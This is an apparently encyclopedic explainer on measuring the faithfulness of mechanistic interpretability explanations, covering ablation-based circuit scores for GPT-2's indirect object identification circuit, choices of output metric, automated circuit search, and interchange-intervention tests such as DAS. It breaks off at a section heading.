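# Measuring the faithfulness of interpretability explanations: metrics, primary and secondary reporting, and misleading scores

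## What a faithfulness score is

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation of a neural network matches what the network computes, and a faithfulness score expresses that degree as a number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability propose such explanations after studying a trained network, usually a language model, to identify the components or algorithm behind a particular behaviour. To calculate the score, they usually disable the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, run the rest, and compare the output with that of the intact network.

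### A language model and one of its tasks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the logits. They change with every prompt, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. At each token position, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mixture of the information held at their positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units are called neurons, transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called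 the residual stream, from which later components take their input.

The best-studied explanation at this level concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, which is the person who receives something. John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. The task is therefore called indirect object identification, or IOI.

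Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model mainly by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The average difference over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and on a single prompt a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name outscored the other in 99.3% of the prompts, but a third word can still outscore both. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on its own set of IOI prompts was 79.7%. The logit difference measures only the choice between Mary and John, which is what the explanation is about.

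A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out roughly this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. These heads form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a behaviour.

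### Running the circuit without the rest

A circuit cannot run by itself, because its heads take in the sum of everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Researchers therefore keep the whole model and ablate the components outside the circuit, replacing their activations with values that lack the relevant information. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used average activations instead. Zeros may cause noise because later components rely on an activation's usual level as a kind of constant, which makes zero an unusual input.

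An average depends on which prompts it is taken over. Averages over IOI prompts would preserve the information that one name occurs twice, since that is true of every such prompt. The IOI researchers therefore averaged over counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no obvious recipient. Ablation with these averages removes what varies from prompt to prompt, such as which name is in each position, and keeps what is constant, such as the presence of a name there. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses a circuit counterfactual that changes only the second mention of the subject, so that Mary and John go to the store and Bob gives the drink. It also uses activations from that one matching prompt instead of an average. Such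 choices can change the score considerably, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found for the IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the average logit difference by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10. The circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, the figure that later work quotes as its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running, so the 87% describes the circuit's 26 heads together with all of the model's MLPs. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer in a separate check, the model could no longer do the task.

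### Faithful and plausible explanations

The three-step account of IOI is appealing because a person might solve the task that way, but this isn't evidence that GPT-2 does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The circuit literature relies on this distinction. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts a false account of the model's reasoning, and the defendant's liberty may depend on it.

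Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation reflects the model's process, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help people do their work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. The system need not be this extreme, since any correlation between good-looking explanations and correct outputs will raise users' performance. Usefulness is still worth measuring, but it should be reported separately from faithfulness.

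Circuit researchers can measure interpretability and faithfulness separately. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from features, which are patterns of activation extracted by an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. They had crowdworkers rate how interpretable the features were, and used ablation to measure the circuits' faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, not as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two must disagree on some inputs. If one counterexample is enough for failure, every method fails and the verdict is uninformative. In their view, an explanation might be faithful enough to be useful for one model and task, or for one region of inputs, but not for others. Miller and colleagues take the same view of circuits.

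### Why the test is indirect

Every faithfulness metric tests a consequence of the explanation, because nobody knows the true circuit in a model that learned its task from text. If the proposed components perform the task, disabling the others should change little. Researchers who knew which components of GPT-2 really perform IOI could instead grade a proposed circuit directly, by counting how many of its components belong there (precision) and how many of the true components it includes (recall). Mueller and colleagues do something close to this for one network, which they trained to contain a known circuit.

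A test of this kind needs an assumption that links its result to the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature up to 2020. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third, made by methods that highlight input words, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Circuit scores rely on a version of the first, which can fail because two different processes can give the same outputs on every prompt tested. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that contains two copies of a circuit, either of which is enough for the task. One copy alone would score perfectly, although the model uses both. They therefore also checked completeness (the circuit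 includes every component that matters) and minimality (it includes none it could do without). *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists these two criteria with faithfulness as the standard set.

Researchers were testing explanations by keeping some parts and removing others before they applied the method to circuits. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the input words behind their answers, defines two scores for those highlights. Sufficiency is the model's probability for its answer on the full text minus its probability on the highlighted words alone, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the probability on the full text minus the probability with the highlighted words removed, so a high value is good. If a model gives the answer "Forest" a probability of 0.90 on a full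 question, 0.85 on the highlighted words alone and 0.20 without them, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.70. The benchmark's results also show that faithfulness and plausibility can rank methods differently on real data. On film reviews, highlights taken from a model's attention weights agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked than highlights from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the text (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement). But LIME's highlights had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, with random highlights at 0.058. Circuit researchers apply the same two operations to internal components, running the model with only the circuit intact or with only the circuit ablated.

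### The normalised formula

The 87% for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio, the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. Miller and colleagues call it the logit difference recovered. Much later work uses a version that Marks and colleagues set out and that Mueller and colleagues adopted for their benchmark:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference averaged over many prompts. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated, called the "empty circuit". Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.5 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty circuit. The normalised score is then (3.5 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.0 ÷ 3.5, or 0.857, and the plain ratio is 3.5 ÷ 4.0, or 0.875.

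The subtraction removes the performance that remains when no component carries information about the particular prompt. Marks and colleagues call this the model's "prior" performance. Under mean ablation, the model still has information about the task in general but none about the specific input, so this performance should not be credited to the circuit. The correction is small in the example, but it can be larger. If the empty circuit had scored 3.0, the plain ratio would still be 0.875, but the normalised score would drop to 0.5. If it had scored −0.5, slightly favouring the wrong name, the normalised score would be 0.889, above the plain ratio. A score of "0.87" may therefore mean different things in two papers, and a reader needs the baseline to compare them.

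A score of 1 means that the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one. Scores can also be above 1 or below 0. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for garden-path sentences, whose openings invite a misreading, in a model from the open Pythia family. One circuit scored 0.20 and another 3.48. The second circuit is less faithful than a circuit that scores 1 because it exaggerates the preference it should reproduce, probably because the ablation also removed components that work against that preference. A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the empty one. If the full model barely beats the empty circuit, the denominator is close to zero, and small changes in the circuit's output cause large changes in the score.

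The formula doesn't specify m, the ablation or the prompts, and current papers choose them differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the logit difference and mean ablation to study how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. For each variant of the task, they selected neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and scored the circuit on 40 others, so the score doesn't just reflect a good fit to the prompts used in the search. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.95 for a circuit of 11 neurons, based on the probability of one word in one prompt, with ablated values set to zero. The circuit's small size is more informative than its high score, which partly reflects the stopping rule, because the search added neurons until the circuit met its targets for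 faithfulness and completeness.

A study's primary metric is the measure used to judge its main claim, ideally named before anyone has seen the results. A secondary metric is any other measure reported to qualify or check the primary result, such as the number of neurons reported alongside a faithfulness score. Some researchers choose not to name a primary metric. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, called their public ranking a "results board" because they did not want to privilege any single metric.

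## Ablation tests of a circuit

The result of an ablation test depends on the prompts, the parts and the measure of output that the researcher chooses.

### The procedure

The researcher first collects prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and pairs each one with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer or no obvious answer. The researcher then decides what to count as a part of the model. Wang and colleagues treated each attention head at each token position as a separate part, so a head can belong to their circuit at one word and not at the next. The IOI circuit includes 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs. Other researchers treat every connection between two components as a part. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted about 32,000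 connections in GPT-2 small. When the parts are connections, a head can stay in the circuit while most of its inputs come from the counterfactual prompt.

The test itself has four steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store its activations. For mean ablation, do this for many counterfactual prompts and average the results.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, and overwrite every part outside the circuit with its stored value.
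3. Compare the output with that of the intact model on the original prompt.
4. Repeat for all the prompts and average.

In step 2, the components inside the circuit still compute their activations, but from inputs that the ablation has altered. If the circuit lacks something that one of its heads depends on, that head's output changes and the error passes to later layers. Wang and colleagues averaged activations only over prompts from the same sentence template, because the same position may hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

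### Three criteria for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues wrote a formula for each of their three criteria, in which F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of components from the circuit. The symbol ∖ means "without", so M∖K is the full model with K ablated, and C∖K is the model with both K and everything outside the circuit ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit performs the task about as well as the model.
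- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K. The circuit and the model still match after the same damage to both.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is some K not containing v for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every component makes a difference in at least one setting.

The IOI circuit's faithfulness gap is 0.46, the shortfall behind its score of 87%.

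The other two formulas make the most sense for a model with a redundant component. Suppose that two heads, A and B, can each do a job alone, so the logit difference is 4 if at least one works and 0 if neither does. One researcher proposes a circuit containing only A, and another proposes one containing both.

| Heads ablated (K) | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
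| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | – | 0 |

Both circuits score 100% on faithfulness. But when A is ablated, the full model still has a logit difference of 4 because B produces it, while the circuit with only A drops to 0. The A-only circuit therefore fails completeness by the largest possible margin. The circuit with both heads matches the model in every row.

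The example also shows why the minimality formula contains a K. In the larger circuit, ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, so both heads look dispensable. But once B is ablated, ablating A as well lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so A passes the minimality test.

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads copy the recipient's name to the output, but ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added the eight of these with the largest effect to the circuit and called them backup name movers. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

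Testing completeness in full would mean trying every K, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. They tried 10 random sets and then each functional class of heads, such as all the name movers. In both cases the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. They also searched for sets that produced a large gap, building K one component at a time. The largest gap they found was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, but here a higher percentage is worse.) The sets from the search mixed heads of different classes and had no obvious meaning, so it remains unclear what the circuit lacks.

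Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and some heads only just met it. For most heads, K was the rest of the head's own class, but a few needed a more careful choice. A more thorough search for K makes minimality easier to pass, since one good K is enough, and completeness harder, since one bad K is enough to fail. Neither result means much unless the researcher reports how thorough the search was.

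Faithfulness alone does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit from 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads, leaving out the eight backup name movers, some minor heads, and two "negative name movers" that push the answer away from the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. But when they ablated random sets or whole classes of heads, the model kept working where the naive circuit failed, which showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. Under the adversarial search, the naive and full circuits did about equally badly.

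Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake by the intact model. If GPT-2 finds the recipient by discarding the repeated name, repeating the recipient's name as well should lead to more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence about John instead, as a control, the rate was 0.4%. The test is useful support for the circuit because it involves no ablation, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

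### Counterexamples to the formulas

The formulas don't always agree with the plain-language criteria behind them. Niels and Iván show this with small imaginary models in a LessWrong post. In one model, node A performs the task perfectly, a second node always outputs +1, and a third always outputs −1. The model adds the three outputs, so the constants cancel. If a researcher ablates just one of the constant nodes by setting its output to zero, the total is wrong and performance drops from 1 to 0.

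The circuit made of A and the +1 node scores 0, so it is unfaithful. It is also incomplete, because K can be the empty set, in which case the completeness formula reduces to the faithfulness formula. Deleting the +1 node leaves only A, which passes, so removing a part can make a circuit complete, even though the word "incomplete" suggests that something is missing.

Minimality has a similar problem. The circuit with all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, since removing any one node changes the score. But A alone also meets all three criteria, so the two constant nodes are unnecessary. The formula doesn't detect this because it removes one node at a time, and these two can only be removed together. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should cover sets of nodes, which would again require trying every subset.

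Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants count as a single node, removing that node changes nothing, so the three-part circuit is no longer minimal. A circuit that fails minimality can therefore pass if a researcher splits a node in two. One would expect the reverse, because a finer division should expose more parts the circuit can do without.

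Because the minimality formula takes the absolute size of a change, harmful nodes can also pass the test. The circuit of A and the −1 node counts as minimal even though removing the −1 node would repair it. That result is absurd, but using the absolute size helps with the IOI circuit. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a formula that counted only drops would exclude heads that the model does use.

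Their counterexample is an extreme case of the problem with using zero ablation to measure faithfulness. If a part's output is constant but not zero, setting it to zero may sharply lower the circuit's score, whereas replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing.

Exact cancellation is contrived, although Niels and Iván point out that their examples still work when the constants are slightly noisy. Their remarks on backup heads apply directly to real models. A circuit must include every backup head to score well on completeness, and they think there are arguments for and against this requirement. Eight of the 26 IOI heads are backups. These heads belong in an account of what GPT-2 would do if it were damaged, but it is less clear whether they belong in an account of an ordinary run.

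### What each output measure can miss

Everything above measures performance by the logit difference. Researchers also use the probability of the correct answer, accuracy (the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranks first) and KL divergence. KL divergence compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens with the circuit's. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t)), where P(t) is the model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the circuit's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

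The measures can rank circuits in opposite orders. Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary, and P and Q are two circuits for it. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John".

| | Mary | John | them | Logit difference | Top word | KL divergence from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 3.22 | Mary | 0 |
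| Circuit P | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 3.22 | them | 0.15 |
| Circuit Q | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.61 | Mary | 0.06 |

P is perfect by logit difference and Q loses half of the model's performance, but Q is better by each of the other measures. P preserves the model's choice between Mary and John but not its tendency to produce a name at all. Q makes John five times as likely while preserving the probability of Mary.

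Whether P's fault matters depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) argues that it usually doesn't matter when the goal is to locate components. The paper gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. This head affects the output but has no part in deciding which name is correct, so it shouldn't appear in a circuit for indirect object identification. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the head's effect. Measuring only the probability or the logit of "Mary" would make the head appear to have a role in the task.

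Their other argument concerns components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda studied activation patching, which finds important components by running the model on a counterfactual prompt, restoring one component's activation from the original prompt, and measuring how far the original answer comes back. In one experiment, the counterfactual prompt reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03. Restoring a harmful component could then lower that average by at most 0.03, since probabilities can't go below zero. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so they missed it. With counterfactual prompts that used three unrelated names, the answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither negative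 head using probability but both using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

The choice of measure also changed their findings about how GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, recalls facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Researchers had proposed that the important processing happens at the last token of the subject's name. In one setting, when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, restoring MLP activations at that token had 1.74 times the effect of restoring them at the middle tokens, which favours the proposal. When they used logit difference, the ratio was only 0.77, which does not.

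These experiments test single components, while a faithfulness score applies to a finished circuit, but probability has the same limits as a metric in both cases. Probability also flattens out near 1. In a choice between two names, an increase from 0.99 to 0.999 looks negligible, but the logit difference rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

The logit difference has the opposite weakness, because it ignores every token outside the chosen pair. It also needs one right answer and one wrong answer, which some tasks don't have. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", any two-digit number above 17 is a sensible continuation. Researchers studying this "greater-than" task therefore subtract the total probability of the invalid numbers from that of the valid ones. Conmy and colleagues found that the known circuit for the task scored 72% on this measure, compared with 84% for the model, with a KL divergence of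 0.078.

Accuracy is easy to understand but coarse. A circuit's logit difference can fall from 3 to 0.3 without changing its accuracy, because the correct name still scores higher. Accuracy also depends on whether the correct name has to score higher than only the other name or than every token in the vocabulary. And because the model makes mistakes, a more accurate circuit may be less faithful to it. Some researchers therefore check error agreement, which is how often the circuit repeats the model's wrong answers.

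KL divergence is the most inclusive measure, so it also counts differences in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task. It doesn't show whether the circuit performs the task better or worse than the model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both KL divergence and accuracy, since accuracy doesn't count the unrelated words.

### Searching for a circuit with KL divergence

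The choice of measure becomes more important when a program searches for the circuit, because the program will select circuits that score well even if they have flaws the measure misses. Conmy and colleagues wrote one of the first such programs, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the value of each incoming connection with the value from a counterfactual prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The connections left at the end form the circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

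Conmy and colleagues also ran the search with each task's own measure. They compared the resulting circuits with those that researchers had found by hand, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and guessing gives about 0.5. On IOI, the search scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On greater-than, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with probability difference. On a third task, completing Python documentation, the two scores were nearly equal. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the handmade circuits are an imperfect standard, because researchers may have missed connections or included unnecessary ones.

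A search that maximises the logit difference will discard any component that lowers it. Some of the IOI circuits that Conmy and colleagues found this way had logit differences above 15, several times the model's own. They are bad explanations of the model because they perform the task far more strongly than it does. Matching the model's logit difference instead of maximising it made the search unstable. During one run, the circuit's logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, and ACDC kept or removed a component depending on whether the circuit was above or below the model at that moment. KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalises any departure from the model.

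ACDC had difficulty finding the negative name movers under either measure. When it optimised the logit difference, it didn't recover them at any threshold. With KL divergence and a moderate threshold, it found nine heads, all in the IOI circuit but none of them negative. It found the negative heads only at a much lower threshold, which left 443 connections, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

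Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference but accept KL divergence as reasonable. The two recommendations are compatible, since one group wanted a target that a search could not easily exploit and the other wanted to isolate the components behind a particular choice. For a finished circuit, reporting both is cheap and informative. The results for the Python task, which Conmy and colleagues ran on a small four-layer model, show why:

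| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Handmade, all connections between 8 heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Handmade, selected connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

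Both measures put the five circuits in the same order, but the KL column alone doesn't show that the last three favour a wrong answer on average. The largest ACDC circuit still differs noticeably from the model across the vocabulary, which can't be seen from its logit difference of 0.58. For the IOI circuit, Conmy and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the model, and a KL divergence of 0.44. They used a single sentence template and ablated connections instead of heads, so their numbers differ from the original 3.10 and 3.56.

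### Removing signal and restoring signal

ACDC judges a connection by the effect of removing the original prompt's signal from it. A search can also start from a run on the counterfactual prompt and restore the original signal piece by piece. Chen and colleagues explain why these two searches find different circuits by describing the inputs to a component as forming one of three logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them, so each contributes separately.

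Chen and colleagues illustrate the gates with a toy network in which two heads feed one unit. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated. The AND unit outputs 1 only if the sum of the heads' outputs reaches 2, and the OR unit outputs 1 if the sum reaches 1. In the ADDER version, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the unit outputs their sum.

| Gate | Both active | Remove one head | Both ablated | Restore one head |
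|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

Removing one head from the AND gate changes the output from 1 to 0, so a search by removal finds both heads. Restoring only one head leaves the output at 0, so a search by restoration finds neither. With the OR gate, restoration finds both heads and removal finds neither. Both searches work with ADDER gates.

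The redundant heads A and B from the earlier example form an OR gate. Suppose ACDC tests A first. Removing A doesn't change the output, because B takes over, so ACDC discards A permanently. Removing B then destroys the output, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. The circuit is faithful either way, but which head it contains depends on the search order. Faster methods estimate each connection's effect while all the others remain intact. They do worse here, because neither A nor B seems to matter and they discard both.

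Chen and colleagues ran the searches with both kinds of intervention and combined the results to recover all three gates. They tried this with ACDC and two other search methods in GPT-2 small, on IOI, the greater-than task and a grammatical agreement task. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On IOI, with circuits of 5,000 connections, two ACDC circuits from different random seeds disagreed on about 127 more connections when the search used removal alone than when it used both interventions. The difference was about 510 connections for a method that learns which connections to keep by gradient descent.

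The gates also matched what researchers already knew about the IOI heads. Inputs to an OR gate usually came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, and inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues labelled a connection AND if only the removal search found it, OR if only the restoration search found it, and ADDER if both did. If one search returns a larger circuit than the other, however, some ADDER connections get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the two circuits the same number of connections, which kept their measure of mislabelling acceptably low but doesn't guarantee that every label is correct.

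### Ablating the circuit instead of the rest

A faithfulness test does not detect when a circuit is missing half of an OR gate. Researchers can detect this by reversing the test, which means ablating the circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact, and checking that the behaviour disappears. In the example with two redundant heads, ablating the circuit that contains only A leaves the logit difference at 4, so the circuit fails this test. Ablating both heads reduces the difference to 0. ERASER's comprehensiveness score applies the same idea to highlighted words.

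Chen and colleagues call this test completeness, following other recent work, although Wang and colleagues use that word for the formula with every subset K. If K is the whole circuit, then C∖K is the empty circuit and the formula becomes |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|. This is small only if the model without the circuit performs about as badly as a model with everything ablated. The reversed test is therefore one of the millions of cases in the original definition. It needs only one extra run per prompt, and its result doesn't depend on which subsets the researcher samples. But a circuit can pass it and still fail for some smaller K, as the IOI circuit did under the adversarial search.

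Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that ablating a circuit from the full model provides information beyond a faithfulness score. For ACDC and the gradient-descent method, circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as circuits of the same size from removal alone. But ablating the combined-search circuits from the full model did visibly more damage, as measured by both accuracy and KL divergence.

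The reversed test works better as a secondary measure than as a primary one, because it is too easy to pass. Ablating either input of an AND gate destroys the output, so a circuit with only one of them passes even though it couldn't perform the task. The whole model also passes, and so may a single component that the model needs for almost everything. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task, and Wang and colleagues found that it was the only MLP whose removal on its own seriously harmed IOI. If someone proposed that layer as the IOI circuit, it would pass the test but explain nothing about how the model picks a name. Passing is informative when the circuit is also small and faithful, and when ablating a random circuit of the same size does much less harm.

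## Interchange tests of a proposed algorithm

Ablation tests check whether a set of components is enough for a task, but researchers usually claim more. Wang and colleagues, for example, also assigned each group of heads in the IOI circuit a step in a procedure. This amounts to claiming that the model follows an algorithm, in which it computes certain intermediate values, or variables, and stores each in a particular place. Researchers can test such a claim by changing one of those values inside the network and using the algorithm to predict the new output. If the predictions always hold, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory, in which an intelligible algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network's low-level details.

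### Swapping a single value

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with two-digit addition. A child adding 17 and 25 first adds the units (7 + 5 = 12), writes down the 2, and carries the 1. The child then adds the tens and the carried 1 (1 + 2 + 1 = 4). The hypothesis is that a language model also computes a carry and stores it in two features of the residual stream at the second number's token.

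The test, called an interchange intervention, needs a base prompt (here "17+25=") and a counterfactual prompt (here "30+47="), which has no carry because 0 + 7 is less than 10.

1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the carry its value from the counterfactual, which is 0. The tens now add up to 3, so the algorithm outputs 32.
2. Run the network on the counterfactual and store the activation at the proposed location.
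3. Run the network on the base and overwrite that location with the stored activation.
4. Compare the two outputs. If the network also answers 32, the trial is a success.

Because 32 is not the correct answer to either sum, the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. It would still output 42 if the location had no effect on the answer, and it would output 77 if the location held the whole total.

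Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of trials that succeed:

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all swaps)

In Mueller and colleagues' own tests, the best location for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B reached 65%.

The usefulness of an IIA score depends on the pairs of prompts tested. If both sums have a carry, the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer, so even a location that plays no part in addition passes the trial. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out the pairs that matter. They discard every pair in which the model gets either prompt wrong, so their scores don't cover the model's mistakes.

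### Learning where a variable is

A variable may be spread over many neurons, and each neuron may hold parts of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

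The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores the first input, stores the second, and checks that both are 1. If h₁ holds the first input, then with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, swapping h₁ should change the first input to 1 and the answer to "true". But the swap sets h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

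The algorithm is right, but the proposed location is wrong. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden activations back recovers x₁ and x₂ on separate axes. Swapping the value on the first of these axes and undoing the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The total is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

The same network shows why a high IIA needs a baseline. Swapping h₁, the wrong location, fails on only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and counterfactual, so its IIA is 94%. A location with no effect would score 75%, because most swaps of the first input don't change the algorithm's answer.

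The activations at one position in a language model may have thousands of dimensions, so nobody can guess the right rotation. Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation. The researcher picks a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable should occupy. For each pair of prompts, DAS rotates both activations, copies the first k coordinates from the counterfactual to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights never change. Choosing k takes trial and error, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids by learning k as well.

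Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects. It outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs (A, A, B, B) or in neither (A, B, C, D), and "false" if they match in only one (A, B, C, C). The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. DAS found a rotation of the first layer with an IIA of 100%, while the best score from a search over groups of neurons was 60%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance (50%).

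Their second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what a variable represents. A version of the language model BERT had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS located a variable for whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the space that DAS had found, and it separated the two words' identities with an IIA of up to 98%. The model had apparently stored the two words rather than whether one implies the other. The same check on the equality network gave a score of 51%, so that network does seem to store the abstract relation.

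### Why DAS needs held-out tests

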